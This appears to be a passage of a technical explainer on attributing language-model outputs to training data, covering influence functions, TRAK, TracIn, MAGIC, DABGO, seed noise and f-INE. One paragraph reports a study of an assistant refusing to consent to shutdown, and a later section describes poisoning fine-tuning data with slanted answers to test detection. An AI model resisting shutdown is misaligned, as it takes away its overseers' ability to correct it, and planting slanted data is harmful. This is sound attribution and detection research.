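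The vaccine study has the same problem. If its 2,000 articles raised the rate of harmful answers by 4.8 points, each article added an average of 0.0024 points. With ten times as many articles, the same calculation gives 0.0004 points per article. A court or regulator that used this average to set a penalty would charge the publisher of one article six times as much in the first case, although only the number of other articles differs.

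Even at a fixed dose, the documents in a group don't contribute equally. The first exposure to a fact produces the largest jump, but the model has longer to forget it. With the decay rate used earlier, a passage whose effect peaked 10 steps before the end of training would keep 42 percentage points more of its gain than one that peaked 1,000 steps before. Documents that state the claim plainly also have a larger effect than vague ones. Dividing the group's total effect by its size hides these differences. To find the effect of one document at its actual place in training, the experimenter has to vary that document and keep the rest of the group fixed.

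## How can contribution be estimated without retraining?

Removing one document and retraining the model measures the document's effect directly, but requires a full training run for each document. An influence function replaces that run with a calculation on the trained model. It estimates how the model would differ if one example had counted slightly more in training, which is a smaller change than removing the example. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

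### The influence function

Training looks for the parameter values that minimize the average loss over all n examples. If it finds them, the gradient of the average loss is zero at those values, because a smooth function is flat at its minimum.

Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss on z, and the bottom of the valley shifts slightly. At the new bottom, the slope of the average loss and the pull of the extra weight cancel out:

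∇L(θ) + ε × ∇ℓ(z) = 0

Here θ is the list of parameters at the new bottom, L is the average loss, ℓ(z) is the loss on the example and ∇ means "the gradient of". How far the parameters move depends on how quickly the slope changes along the way. This is measured by the Hessian, H, a table with one row and one column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for the row's parameter changes as the column's parameter moves. The slope changes faster in a steep, narrow valley than in a wide, shallow one, so the parameters don't have to move as far to balance the extra weight.

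For a small move, the new slope is roughly H times the move. Substituting this gives:

move ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature when there are many parameters. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The last step multiplies the move by the gradient of the target behaviour f, such as the log-odds of "Eiffel":

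change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

The example's contribution is the same number with the opposite sign.

A model with one parameter makes the formula easy to check. Suppose the data are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the model guesses the same number, θ, for every point. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean, 2. The loss on the 8 is (θ − 8)², which has a gradient of −12 at θ = 2, and the Hessian is 2. The formula predicts that removing the 8 will change the guess by ¼ × (−12) / 2, which is −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of the remaining points is 0.

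The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of all four points, including the quarter that comes from the 8. Removing the 8 lowers the Hessian to 1.5, and ¼ × (−12) / 1.5 gives exactly −2. Deng and colleagues describe this correction as a one-step Newton update.

With a million points, each would supply a millionth of the curvature, and the formula's error would almost disappear. The error may be larger for rare facts. If only a few pages mention who designed the Corvane lighthouse, they could supply most of the curvature in the directions that encode the answer, however much other text there is. The formula would then understate the effect of removing one of those pages, and understate the effect of removing all of them even more.

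### Why the assumptions fail for large networks

The derivation assumes that the valley has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neither is true of a large language model.

Some directions in a network's loss are almost flat, and others curve downwards. Dividing by a curvature near zero gives implausibly large estimates. If the curvature in the example above were 0.001 instead of 2, the formula would predict a change of 3,000. Researchers therefore add a constant to the curvature in every direction. This is called damping, and works like a penalty for moving the parameters far from their current values. Deng and colleagues warn that the constant affects accuracy and is hard to choose without true values to compare against. Many methods also replace the Hessian with a similar table built from gradients, the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, which never has negative curvature.

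Developers also stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, show that the scores for fine-tuning examples then partly reflect what the base model had already learned and how far training had progressed. They correct for this by subtracting the base model's scores and averaging over checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They also drop the Hessian, which describes the loss's curvature, arguing that it hardly affects the scores. This leaves only the product of two gradients. That shortcut is doubtful in general, because Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found that on a small GPT-2 model, scores without the curvature predicted the results of retraining much less well.

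In 2022, Bae and co-authors found that influence functions in real networks measure what they called the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this is how the finished model would respond if an engineer changed the weight of one training example and adjusted the parameters, with penalties for moving them far and for changing the model's other predictions. The score for a Corvane page therefore estimates the effect of a small adjustment to the existing model, rather than the behavior of a model that never trained on the page and may have learned something else instead.

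In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) tested their estimates against this response function but did not examine how well the function matches the effects of training. They expect the function to miss large reorganisations inside a model.

Influence scores can also understate the contribution of falsehoods that the model has learned well. When a model already predicts an example confidently, the example's gradient is small, and so is its influence score. A Corvane page that the model has learned almost word for word could therefore rank below one it has barely learned.

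### EK-FAC: a smaller Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, storing it would take four million terabytes.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) reduces the table describing the model's curvature to about the size of the model. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is a signal coming into the layer multiplied by an error coming back from the output. EK-FAC treats the signals and errors as statistically independent, so it can approximate the layer's curvature with two small tables, one for each. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact table has 281 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million between them. EK-FAC then corrects the amount of curvature along the directions given by the two tables' eigenvectors.

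Even with EK-FAC, an engineer looking for influential examples needs a gradient for every example searched, and each gradient is as large as the model. Li, Le and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and about 233,000 training sequences. Storing the curvature took only 2.1 GiB, but scoring 487 test sequences took 20 hours because EK-FAC recomputed all the training gradients.

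Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation needed per question by computing each training gradient once and using it for dozens of questions. This let them apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest model before that was a vision model with 300 million. They left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. Some of the answers they studied came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence for the pretrained model, so their scores do not measure what fine-tuning contributed.

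*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the method to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. It estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents and searched a random sample of 5 million, because searching all the pretraining data was intractable. Such a sample can show what kind of text influences a model, but it would probably miss all four Corvane pages.

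The alternative is to select candidates by searching for shared words, as Grosse and colleagues also did. That would find the Corvane pages easily, but could miss examples that influence the answer without mentioning lighthouses, such as fine-tuning examples that taught the model to go along with whatever a user assumes.

A chatbot's answer may depend on both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to trace a fine-tuned model's outputs back to pretraining examples. The method needs separate curvature estimates for the pretrained and fine-tuned models. The case study used a 3-billion-parameter model and estimated the pretraining curvature from about 0.33% of the data.

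The order of phrases in the query also affects the result. Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence's influence drops to almost nothing when its key phrases appear in the opposite order from the query. For example, a page that reads "Eiffel designed the lighthouse at Corvane" could get a near-zero score for the query "The designer of the Corvane lighthouse was Eiffel". Testing both orders would be safer.

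### TRAK: compressed gradients

An engineer who expects to investigate many outputs can compute each training example's gradient once, compress it and store it. TRAK, which Park and co-authors introduced in 2023, compresses gradients by random projection. It multiplies a gradient with millions of entries by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a list of a few thousand numbers. These shorter lists roughly preserve how closely two gradients align.

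TRAK also treats the log-odds of each correct token as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. The curvature then fits in a matrix small enough to invert directly. The derivation includes the correction that makes the toy case exact, but Park and co-authors dropped it after finding that it made little difference. TRAK averages over several trained models or checkpoints to reduce noise. The largest language-model experiment that Deng and colleagues list for the original method used a model with 300 million parameters and kept 4,000 numbers per gradient.

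TrackStar, the method used in the fact-tracing study by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, adapts this approach to an 8-billion-parameter model and its pretraining data. It rescales all gradients to the same length before comparing them, so the score measures how closely the directions of two gradients match, but no longer how much the example changes the output.

In the largest run so far, Li, Le and colleagues scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their method, LoRIF, stores each compressed gradient as the product of two thin tables, which takes far less space than storing it whole. In the most accurate setting, the stored gradients took up 1,335 GiB, and the system scored 1,000 answers against all the examples in about 14 minutes.

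This method would be much harder to apply to pretraining data. At the same 380 kilobytes or so per example, a billion documents would need roughly 380 terabytes of storage. The engineer would also have to compute a gradient for every document, which takes about as much compute as training the model again if it trained on each document only once. The advantage over retraining is that the engineer can reuse the stored gradients for every later question. Li, Le and colleagues leave tests at full pretraining scale to future work.

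Researchers sometimes save computation by calculating scores with a small model and applying them to a larger one. In 2024, Engstrom and co-authors used a 125-million-parameter model to select training data for models ten times its size. But scores from a small model may not explain why a large one gave a particular answer. Grosse and colleagues studied an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequences included a story in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

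*STRIDE* (2026) estimates each example's score from the effects of changing whole subsets of the data, assuming that relatively few examples matter. It took 9.9 hours on a 1.38-billion-parameter model pretrained on 18.2 billion tokens, less than a three-hundredth of the number used for Olmo 3.

### TracIn and SOURCE: following the training path

Most of these scores use only the finished model and ignore when it trained on an example. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, does not settle whether they work equally well for examples from early and late in training. Two older families of methods use the training path.

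TracIn, which Pruthi and co-authors proposed in 2020, adds up how much an example changed the target behaviour each time the model trained on it. If one training step on a Corvane page lowers the loss on "Eiffel" by 0.3, the page gets 0.3. In practice, a step covers a whole batch of examples, so TracIn estimates each example's share from gradients. It also does this at a few saved checkpoints instead of every step:

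TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × ∇f · ∇ℓ(z))

Here f is the loss on the target output, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. With one checkpoint, this is the influence formula without the Hessian. Li, Le and colleagues ran that version on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The compressed gradients took 1,639 GiB, and scoring 1,000 answers took 13 minutes.

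TracIn measures an example's effect when the model trains on it, not how much of that effect remains at the end of training. Chang, Park and colleagues found that models forget much of what they gain from each exposure to a fact, but this would not lower the fact's TracIn score. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while developers of language models generally use optimisers that adjust the step size for each parameter.

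Computing the products during training adds little computation, because training already produces the signals and errors in each layer. But the engineer must choose the test questions before training starts, and probably wouldn't think to include one about the Corvane lighthouse.

The other family estimates what remains. Hara and co-authors showed in 2019 how to carry an example's effect forward from the step where it occurred. For a single parameter, with η as the learning rate, the rule is:

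shift after the next step ≈ (1 − η × H) × current shift

If η × H is 0.1, each step preserves 90% of the shift. After ten steps 35% remains, and after fifty only 0.5%. In a direction with almost no curvature, the shift lasts until the end of training. The formula can therefore represent forgetting, and it doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum. However, using it requires the parameters, batch and learning rate for every step.

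SOURCE, published by Bae and co-authors in 2024, reduces this computation by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. This lets it replace thousands of multiplications with one calculation per segment. It works backwards from the end of training and estimates the curvature with EK-FAC. The engineer needs checkpoints from each segment, but not from every step. A segment can also match a stage of training, which suits models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. Deng and colleagues still regard scaling this family of methods to large models as a significant challenge.

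### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid approximating the curvature at all. Their method, MAGIC, treats the whole training run as one long calculation. The inputs are the weights of the training examples, and the output is the behaviour of the finished model. MAGIC computes how the output would respond to a small change in each weight:

1. Calculate the gradient of the target behaviour at the finished model.
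2. Go back one training step and load the state of the model before it. Calculate how the weight of each example in that batch affected the behaviour through that step.
3. Convert the gradient so that it applies to the earlier state, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up the effects for each example.

MAGIC stores only some of the training states and recomputes the rest, because storing all of them would take too much space. Doubling the length of the run therefore adds only a fixed amount of storage. In practice, analysing each target behaviour takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

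That makes MAGIC slower than retraining the model once without the four Corvane pages. But MAGIC scores every example in the data, whereas retraining once measures the effect of only one removal. The sum of several examples' scores predicts the effect of removing them together. MAGIC is most useful when an engineer has one false output and doesn't know which training examples might have caused it.

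The result is the exact influence function for that training run, but it still only predicts the effect of removing an example. In the toy case, MAGIC would also predict a change of −1.5, because it uses the true rate of change when all four points have full weight. The error comes from assuming that this rate stays constant as a point's weight falls to zero. For the same reason, MAGIC's predictions get worse as the engineer removes more data.

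MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not change the gradient wildly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom say that engineers can often find a smooth variant, though this may take some work. A simple alternative is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but then the examples used before that point get no score. In their largest experiment, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, by training small added tables of weights instead of the whole model.

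MAGIC needs one backward pass through training for each question, so 500 questions require 500 passes, each using as much compute as three to five training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, September 2026) reduced the number of passes by measuring mixtures of questions.

One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of questions, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Chen and colleagues follow each backward pass with a forward pass through training, which measures how much each question has in common with that combination. They then estimate the scores for every question from the combinations measured so far. For 500 questions, using 50 combinations takes 50 backward passes instead of 500, plus 50 forward passes, but the scores are less accurate than MAGIC's.

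They offer two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE keeps the total error across all scores low, so questions with large influence scores count most. SPELL gives every question equal weight, which makes it better at predicting the results of retraining. The largest model they tested had 92 million parameters, and they scored 2,048 examples from its fine-tuning stage.

An engineer studying one falsehood may not need these mixtures. If the target behaviour is the average log-odds of "Eiffel" over a hundred wordings of the question, MAGIC can handle it in one pass because the average is a single number. Sketching is useful when the engineer wants separate scores for many falsehoods, or needs to know which wordings a page affects.

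### DABGO: nudging the model towards and away from an answer

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that measures how training on an answer affects the model's loss on each training example, rather than how each training example affects the answer. It relies on a hypothesis from earlier work that influence in the two directions is closely related.

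DABGO makes two copies of the finished model. It trains each on the generated answer for ten steps, one to make the answer more likely and the other to make it less likely. Both runs use smaller steps for the parameters that matter most to the training data. DABGO then computes the loss of every training example under both copies and ranks the examples by the size of the difference.

Suppose a page crediting Eiffel has a loss of 2.1 under the copy trained towards the "Eiffel" answer and 2.9 under the other copy, giving it a score of 0.8. A page crediting the local engineer might have losses of 2.9 and 2.1 and get the same score, because DABGO ignores the sign of the difference. The ranking could therefore mix pages that support the falsehood with pages that contradict it, so anyone using it to decide what to delete should keep the sign.

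The method scores training examples without computing a separate gradient for each one, and it works on a whole generated sentence. But it needs two passes over the training data for every answer. By the common estimate that a training step takes three times as much compute as calculating a loss, the two passes take about two-thirds of the compute needed to train on the data once. Berdoz and colleagues consider that impractical for large commercial models. They tested GPT-2-style models, and their larger dataset was 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts.

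### What each method requires

| Method | What must be stored | Main cost | Largest language model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Curvature tables, about the size of the model | A gradient for each example searched, shared by a batch of questions | 52 billion parameters | Final weights and data |
| TRAK and its successors | A compressed gradient for each example | One gradient pass over the data for each model or checkpoint used, then fast scoring | 300 million for TRAK, 8 billion for TrackStar, 70 billion for LoRIF | Weights and data |
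| TracIn | Checkpoints, and gradients if reused | One gradient pass per checkpoint | 7 billion, with one checkpoint | Checkpoints, learning rates and data |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints and curvature tables for each segment | Curvature and gradients for each segment | Unclear | Checkpoints, learning rates and data |
| MAGIC | A small number of training states | 3–5 training runs per question | 2 billion, in fine-tuning | The full training setup, including data order |
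| MAGE and SPELL | Training states, as for MAGIC | One backward and one forward pass through training per mixture | 92 million, in fine-tuning | The full training setup, including data order |
| DABGO | Two altered copies of the model | Two passes over the data per answer | GPT-2-style | Final weights and data |

Most of the computation in EK-FAC and DABGO goes into searching the whole dataset. An engineer who already suspects the four Corvane pages can score only those, along with a few thousand random pages to show what an ordinary score looks like. Once the curvature has been estimated, this takes little computation even for a large model. Scoring fewer pages doesn't reduce the computation for MAGIC, because it has to go back through the whole training run either way.

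All of these methods require the model's weights and training documents, not just a chatbot's answers, so the complainants represented by noyb could not run them. The summary of training data that the EU requires companies to publish includes neither the weights nor the documents. An authority would have to obtain both from the company or ask it to do the calculation. For open models such as Olmo 3, anyone with enough computing power can do the calculation.

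The methods a company can use also depend on what it saved during training. It can run EK-FAC or DABGO with only the final weights and the data. If it has deleted its checkpoints and has no record of the order of the data, it cannot use SOURCE, MAGIC or the full version of TracIn on that model.

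## Can one example's effect be told apart from the randomness of training?

Training a model twice on the same data usually produces two different models. If an engineer removes a Corvane page, retrains the model and finds that it names Eiffel less often, the cause may be the missing page or the randomness of training. To tell which, the engineer needs to know how much the answer varies between runs on the same data.

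### Why identical data give different models

Before training starts, the program sets the parameters to random values and shuffles the documents. The random seed determines both. Even with the same seed, processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, unless the engineer turns on settings that prevent this. These small differences tend to grow because each update starts from the parameters that earlier updates produced.

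*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures how much the final loss varies between training runs of a model with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each kind of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produces nearly the whole spread, so fixing the data order removes little of the noise.

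The spread between seeds also depends on the measure. For a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average score over several benchmarks stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 across three seeds. Scores on individual benchmarks can vary much more, as *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports for 1.3-billion-parameter models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 small models with new seeds and found mostly consistent results, but a few outlier runs. An engineer who trains only two or three models could mistake an outlier for the effect of the training example.

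Rare facts are probably among the noisier things to measure. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models agreed less on infrequent tokens and content words than on frequent tokens and function words. The names in the Corvane answer are infrequent content words.

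A page can change the model's top answer in one run but not in another, even if it has the same effect on the log-odds in both. Suppose it always adds 0.2 nats to the log-odds of "Eiffel". That changes the top answer in a run where the log-odds would otherwise be −0.1, but not in one where they would be −0.9, because 0.2 nats is too little to raise them above zero.

Estimated influence scores can also change between training runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. One of the images got a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

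Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the true leave-one-out effect can be distinguished from the randomness of training. They used small image classifiers and training sets of only 150 digits or 500 photographs, where one image should matter far more than one page in a web crawl. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call an effect statistically significant. The average was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs when the models' starting values varied, and 0.025 and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied.

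These p-values probably understate the noise, because the test compares 50 saved models trained with the image to 50 trained without it and counts all 2,500 pairings as independent evidence. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test examples with a stable effect, and advise trusting attribution only for those.

### How many runs would it take?

Suppose the rate of false answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and one page raises the rate by 0.1 points on average. The engineer trains n models with the page and n without it, then compares the average rates. The standard error of the difference, which is how far the measured difference typically falls from the true effect, is √(2/n) points.

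To keep the risk of announcing a nonexistent effect at 5%, the engineer accepts only differences larger than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. This gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570

Testing one page therefore takes about 3,140 training runs, which is feasible only for small models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models for a related purpose, the largest with about a billion parameters.

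The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.01 points would take 157,000 runs on each side, and an effect of one point only 16. If ten pages each add 0.1 points, the engineer can detect their combined effect of one point with 32 runs in total, but won't learn how much each page contributed.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows each model's false-answer rate exactly. If the rate is about 10% and the engineer estimates it from 1,000 sampled answers, the sampling adds almost as much noise as the seeds do, and n rises to about 2,980. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), by contrast, changing only the seed moved the results about twice as much as the test's sampling noise did.

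Pairing the runs can reduce how many are needed. The engineer trains one model with the page and one without it, using the same starting values and the same order for the other documents, and repeats this for many seeds. The number of pairs needed is 1,570 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the paired results. At a correlation of 0.9, 157 pairs are enough.

Li and colleagues used this design to test LoRIF. They chose 50 of 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one GPT-2 model on all the sequences and 50 more, each with a different chosen sequence left out. They left the removed sequence's batch one example short so that later batches didn't shift. Each full model served as the comparison for 50 removals, so the experiment took 2,550 runs.

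Pairing may help much less in a long pretraining run. If removing one early page makes the two runs diverge, their results may differ almost as much as those of two runs with different seeds. The difference within one pair would then be real and perhaps repeatable, but removing a page about gardening could have changed the Corvane answer just as much. An engineer can check for this by removing unrelated pages and measuring how much the answer changes.

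*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, discusses averaging the leave-one-out effect over many training runs, but notes that noise from training often hides the effect of a single example. The same noise affects accuracy checks that retrain on random subsets of the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) estimated that the noise was 3.4 times as large as the signal for an image classifier and 0.4 times as large for GPT-2.

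### Comparing whole distributions

An average over runs can also hide an effect. Suppose that without a certain page, every run produces a model that names Eiffel in 10% of its answers. With the page, nine runs in ten produce a model that never does, and the tenth produces one that always does. The average is 10% either way, but a company releases only one model, so with the page its users would see Eiffel named either never or always, instead of 10% of the time.

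*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the whole distribution of results across runs with and without an example. It offers several measures of the difference, including mean influence, which compares the averages, and another that compares the variances. Wasserstein influence measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. In this case, nine-tenths of the results move by 10 points and the other tenth moves by 90 in the opposite direction, so the mean influence is zero but the root-mean-square distance is 30 points.

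These measures can pick out different examples. In a toy curve-fitting problem, different points had the largest mean influence and the largest Wasserstein influence. Removing the point with the largest Wasserstein influence shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. In a digit classifier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found images whose removal would make the results less variable, and retraining confirmed this.

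To avoid retraining for every example, they train several models on the full data, estimate how each would shift without the example, and use the shifted models in place of retrained ones. They estimate the shift with either influence functions or a calculation that follows the training path. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the calculation along the training path approaches the influence function as training continues, except in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows the loss to have more than one lowest point, but it requires a learning rate that shrinks towards zero and a run that settles in a local minimum, which language model runs rarely do.

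One summary of the dispute over leave-one-out is that the method is "not broken, just noisy". An estimate that disagrees with the result of one retraining may still correctly describe the distribution of effects across many retrainings. But an engineer would have to train many models to confirm that for a single page.

### Could anyone tell whether the page was used?

Panda and colleagues turn the comparison of distributions into a test. An investigator receives one trained model, measures its log-odds for "Eiffel" and has to decide whether the training data included the page. The investigator starts by assuming that it did, and can make two kinds of error:

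- a false alarm (type I error): deciding that the page was missing when the model trained on it
- a miss (type II error): failing to notice that the page was missing

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate. If the page has no effect, the investigator can only guess, and a 5% false-alarm rate comes with a 95% miss rate. The page is more influential the further the curve falls below the miss rates from guessing. Panda and colleagues call influence measured this way f-influence, where f is the curve.

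If the results with and without the page follow two bell curves of equal width, one number describes the whole trade-off. That number, μ, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.64. The sign of μ shows the direction of the effect. In the sample-size example, the page moves the rate by 0.1 points and the seeds move it by 1 point, so μ is 0.1. The table shows how μ relates to detection and the number of runs, assuming the engineer already knows the spread between seeds.

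| μ | Missing page noticed, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 63 |
| 1 | 26% | 16 |
| 3 | 91% | 2 |

μ measures how detectable an effect is, not how large it is. A page that raises the false-answer rate by 10 points has a μ of 1 if the seeds move it by 10 points. A page that raises it by 0.1 points has a μ of 10 if the seeds move it by only 0.01. A company could also lower the μ of every page by making its training more erratic, which would matter if a rule set a limit on μ.

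A single number may not be enough to describe an example's effect when results don't follow a bell curve. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful training examples, A and B. Removing A always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average gain is 0.1 points for both. A developer who retrains once can count on a gain only by removing A, but one who trains 22 models without B and keeps the best has a 90% chance of gaining a full point.

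Adding ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points to this case makes the two trade-off curves cross. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an investigator would notice A's removal 26% of the time and B's 14.5%. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the figures are 2% for A and 10% for B. Which example counts as more influential therefore depends on how many false alarms the investigator accepts.

Panda and colleagues argue that this problem largely disappears in practice because training consists of many small, similar steps. When enough of these combine, the trade-off curve approaches the one for two bell curves. Every example would then have a single μ, and ranking examples by μ would be valid. But the argument implies that an example like B could not occur in a long training run, and they give no evidence that such examples are rare.

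### The link with differential privacy

The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which limits how far adding or changing one record can shift the distribution of a program's outputs, so that nobody can learn much about any one person's record from the output. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) expresses this limit as a trade-off curve and shows that many steps that each reveal very little combine into the bell-curve case, with a single μ for the whole process.

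A privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset and record, while f-influence concerns particular pages in a particular dataset. If a developer trained a model with a guarantee that μ is at most 1, no single document could have an influence above 1 on any of the model's outputs. Developers usually get such guarantees by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise, which tends to make the model worse.

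Privacy experiments also suggest realistic values of μ. Hayes and colleagues tried to tell from a model's loss on a text whether the model had trained on it. They measured success as the chance of ranking a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. For models trained once on each text, with the usual amount of data for their size, the success rate stayed below 70%. If every text had the same influence on the loss and the results followed bell curves, 70% would correspond to a μ of about 0.74. Training on a text probably affects the model's loss on that text more than it affects most of the model's other behaviour.

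The test's result for a given text could also change with the seed. On average, the probability of correctly identifying a text from the training data had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points between runs. The model also wouldn't necessarily repeat a text that the test could detect. Of the 1,000 texts that the test ranked as most likely to come from the training data, 713 did, but Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A high μ for the loss on a Corvane page therefore wouldn't show that the page makes the model name Eiffel. The investigator would have to calculate μ for that answer.

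### Estimating μ from one run

Measuring μ directly takes hundreds of models trained with and without the page. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, instead collects its evidence from many points in a single run:

1. At each point, take a random batch of training examples and add the page. Score each example against the target output as TracIn does, and average the scores.
2. Do the same with another random batch that does not contain the page.
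3. Train a second model from different starting values and subtract its scores, to reduce trends common to both runs.
4. Treat the two collections of scores as the distributions with and without the page. Try every threshold, calculate μ from the two error rates at each, and keep the value furthest from zero.

Because of step 3, the method needs two training runs. As the data and the model get larger, the compute it needs grows at the same rate as TracIn's.

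To test consistency, Panda and colleagues trained digit classifiers repeatedly with the data in different orders and compared which examples each method selected in each run. f-INE's selections overlapped much more between runs than those of influence functions, TRAK or TracIn. When they gave 20% of the digits wrong labels, f-INE found the mislabelled ones about as well as TracIn did, and better than the other two.

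In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with answers, after adding 50 answers slanted against Joe Biden and 50 against abortion. Negative answers to test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. Each topic had only ten two-option questions, so each increase amounts to a few answers.

They then ranked the training examples by influence and compared f-INE with LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted Biden answers, compared with 44% for LESS. Roughly one in seven examples in f-INE's top 20% was a slanted Biden answer. f-INE's scores also varied less across three seeds. Over the whole dataset, the standard deviation of an example's score, divided by the absolute value of its mean, was 64% lower than for LESS.

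That ratio favours f-INE for a reason unrelated to accuracy. It becomes very large when an average score is close to zero, as many LESS scores may be, while f-INE always keeps the value furthest from zero. Consistent scores can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues regard one gradient method in their experiments as overconfident because its scores for digits were very stable (an average p-value of 0.003) although the true effects were mostly noise (0.33).

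### What the one-run estimate assumes

f-INE never examines a model that trained without the page. Both collections of scores come from models that trained on it, and only the batches differ. The scores therefore describe what the page's gradient would do at each point, which may differ from what the finished model would be like if the page had never been in the data.

The estimate also treats variation between points in a run as if it were variation between runs. Each run has only one set of starting values, and Nguyen and colleagues found that starting values cause more of the noise than data order does. Successive scores also aren't independent, because they come from the same gradually changing model. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) argues that one run can replace many in a privacy audit only if it contains enough independent sources of randomness. Panda and colleagues acknowledge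 the dependence and use the second model to reduce it, but they don't show that this eliminates it.

The bell-curve argument requires many steps that each contribute a little. That is plausible for the Llama test, in which the model trained on every example 15 times. In pretraining, a model may train on a Corvane page only once, so the page's direct effect comes from a single step. Other limiting curves are possible, and *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) looks for them. Even when the bell-curve argument holds, it gives only an upper limit on the influence. If μ is 0.1 for each of 100 steps, the influence over the whole run is at most 0.1 × √100, or 1.

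Choosing the threshold with the largest μ biases the estimate upward. Suppose each collection has 100 scores, and one score from the first and five from the second exceed some threshold. The formula gives a μ with an absolute value of 0.68. But even if the page had no effect, the six highest scores would split five to one or more unevenly about a fifth of the time, and f-INE has more chances to find such a split because it tries many thresholds.

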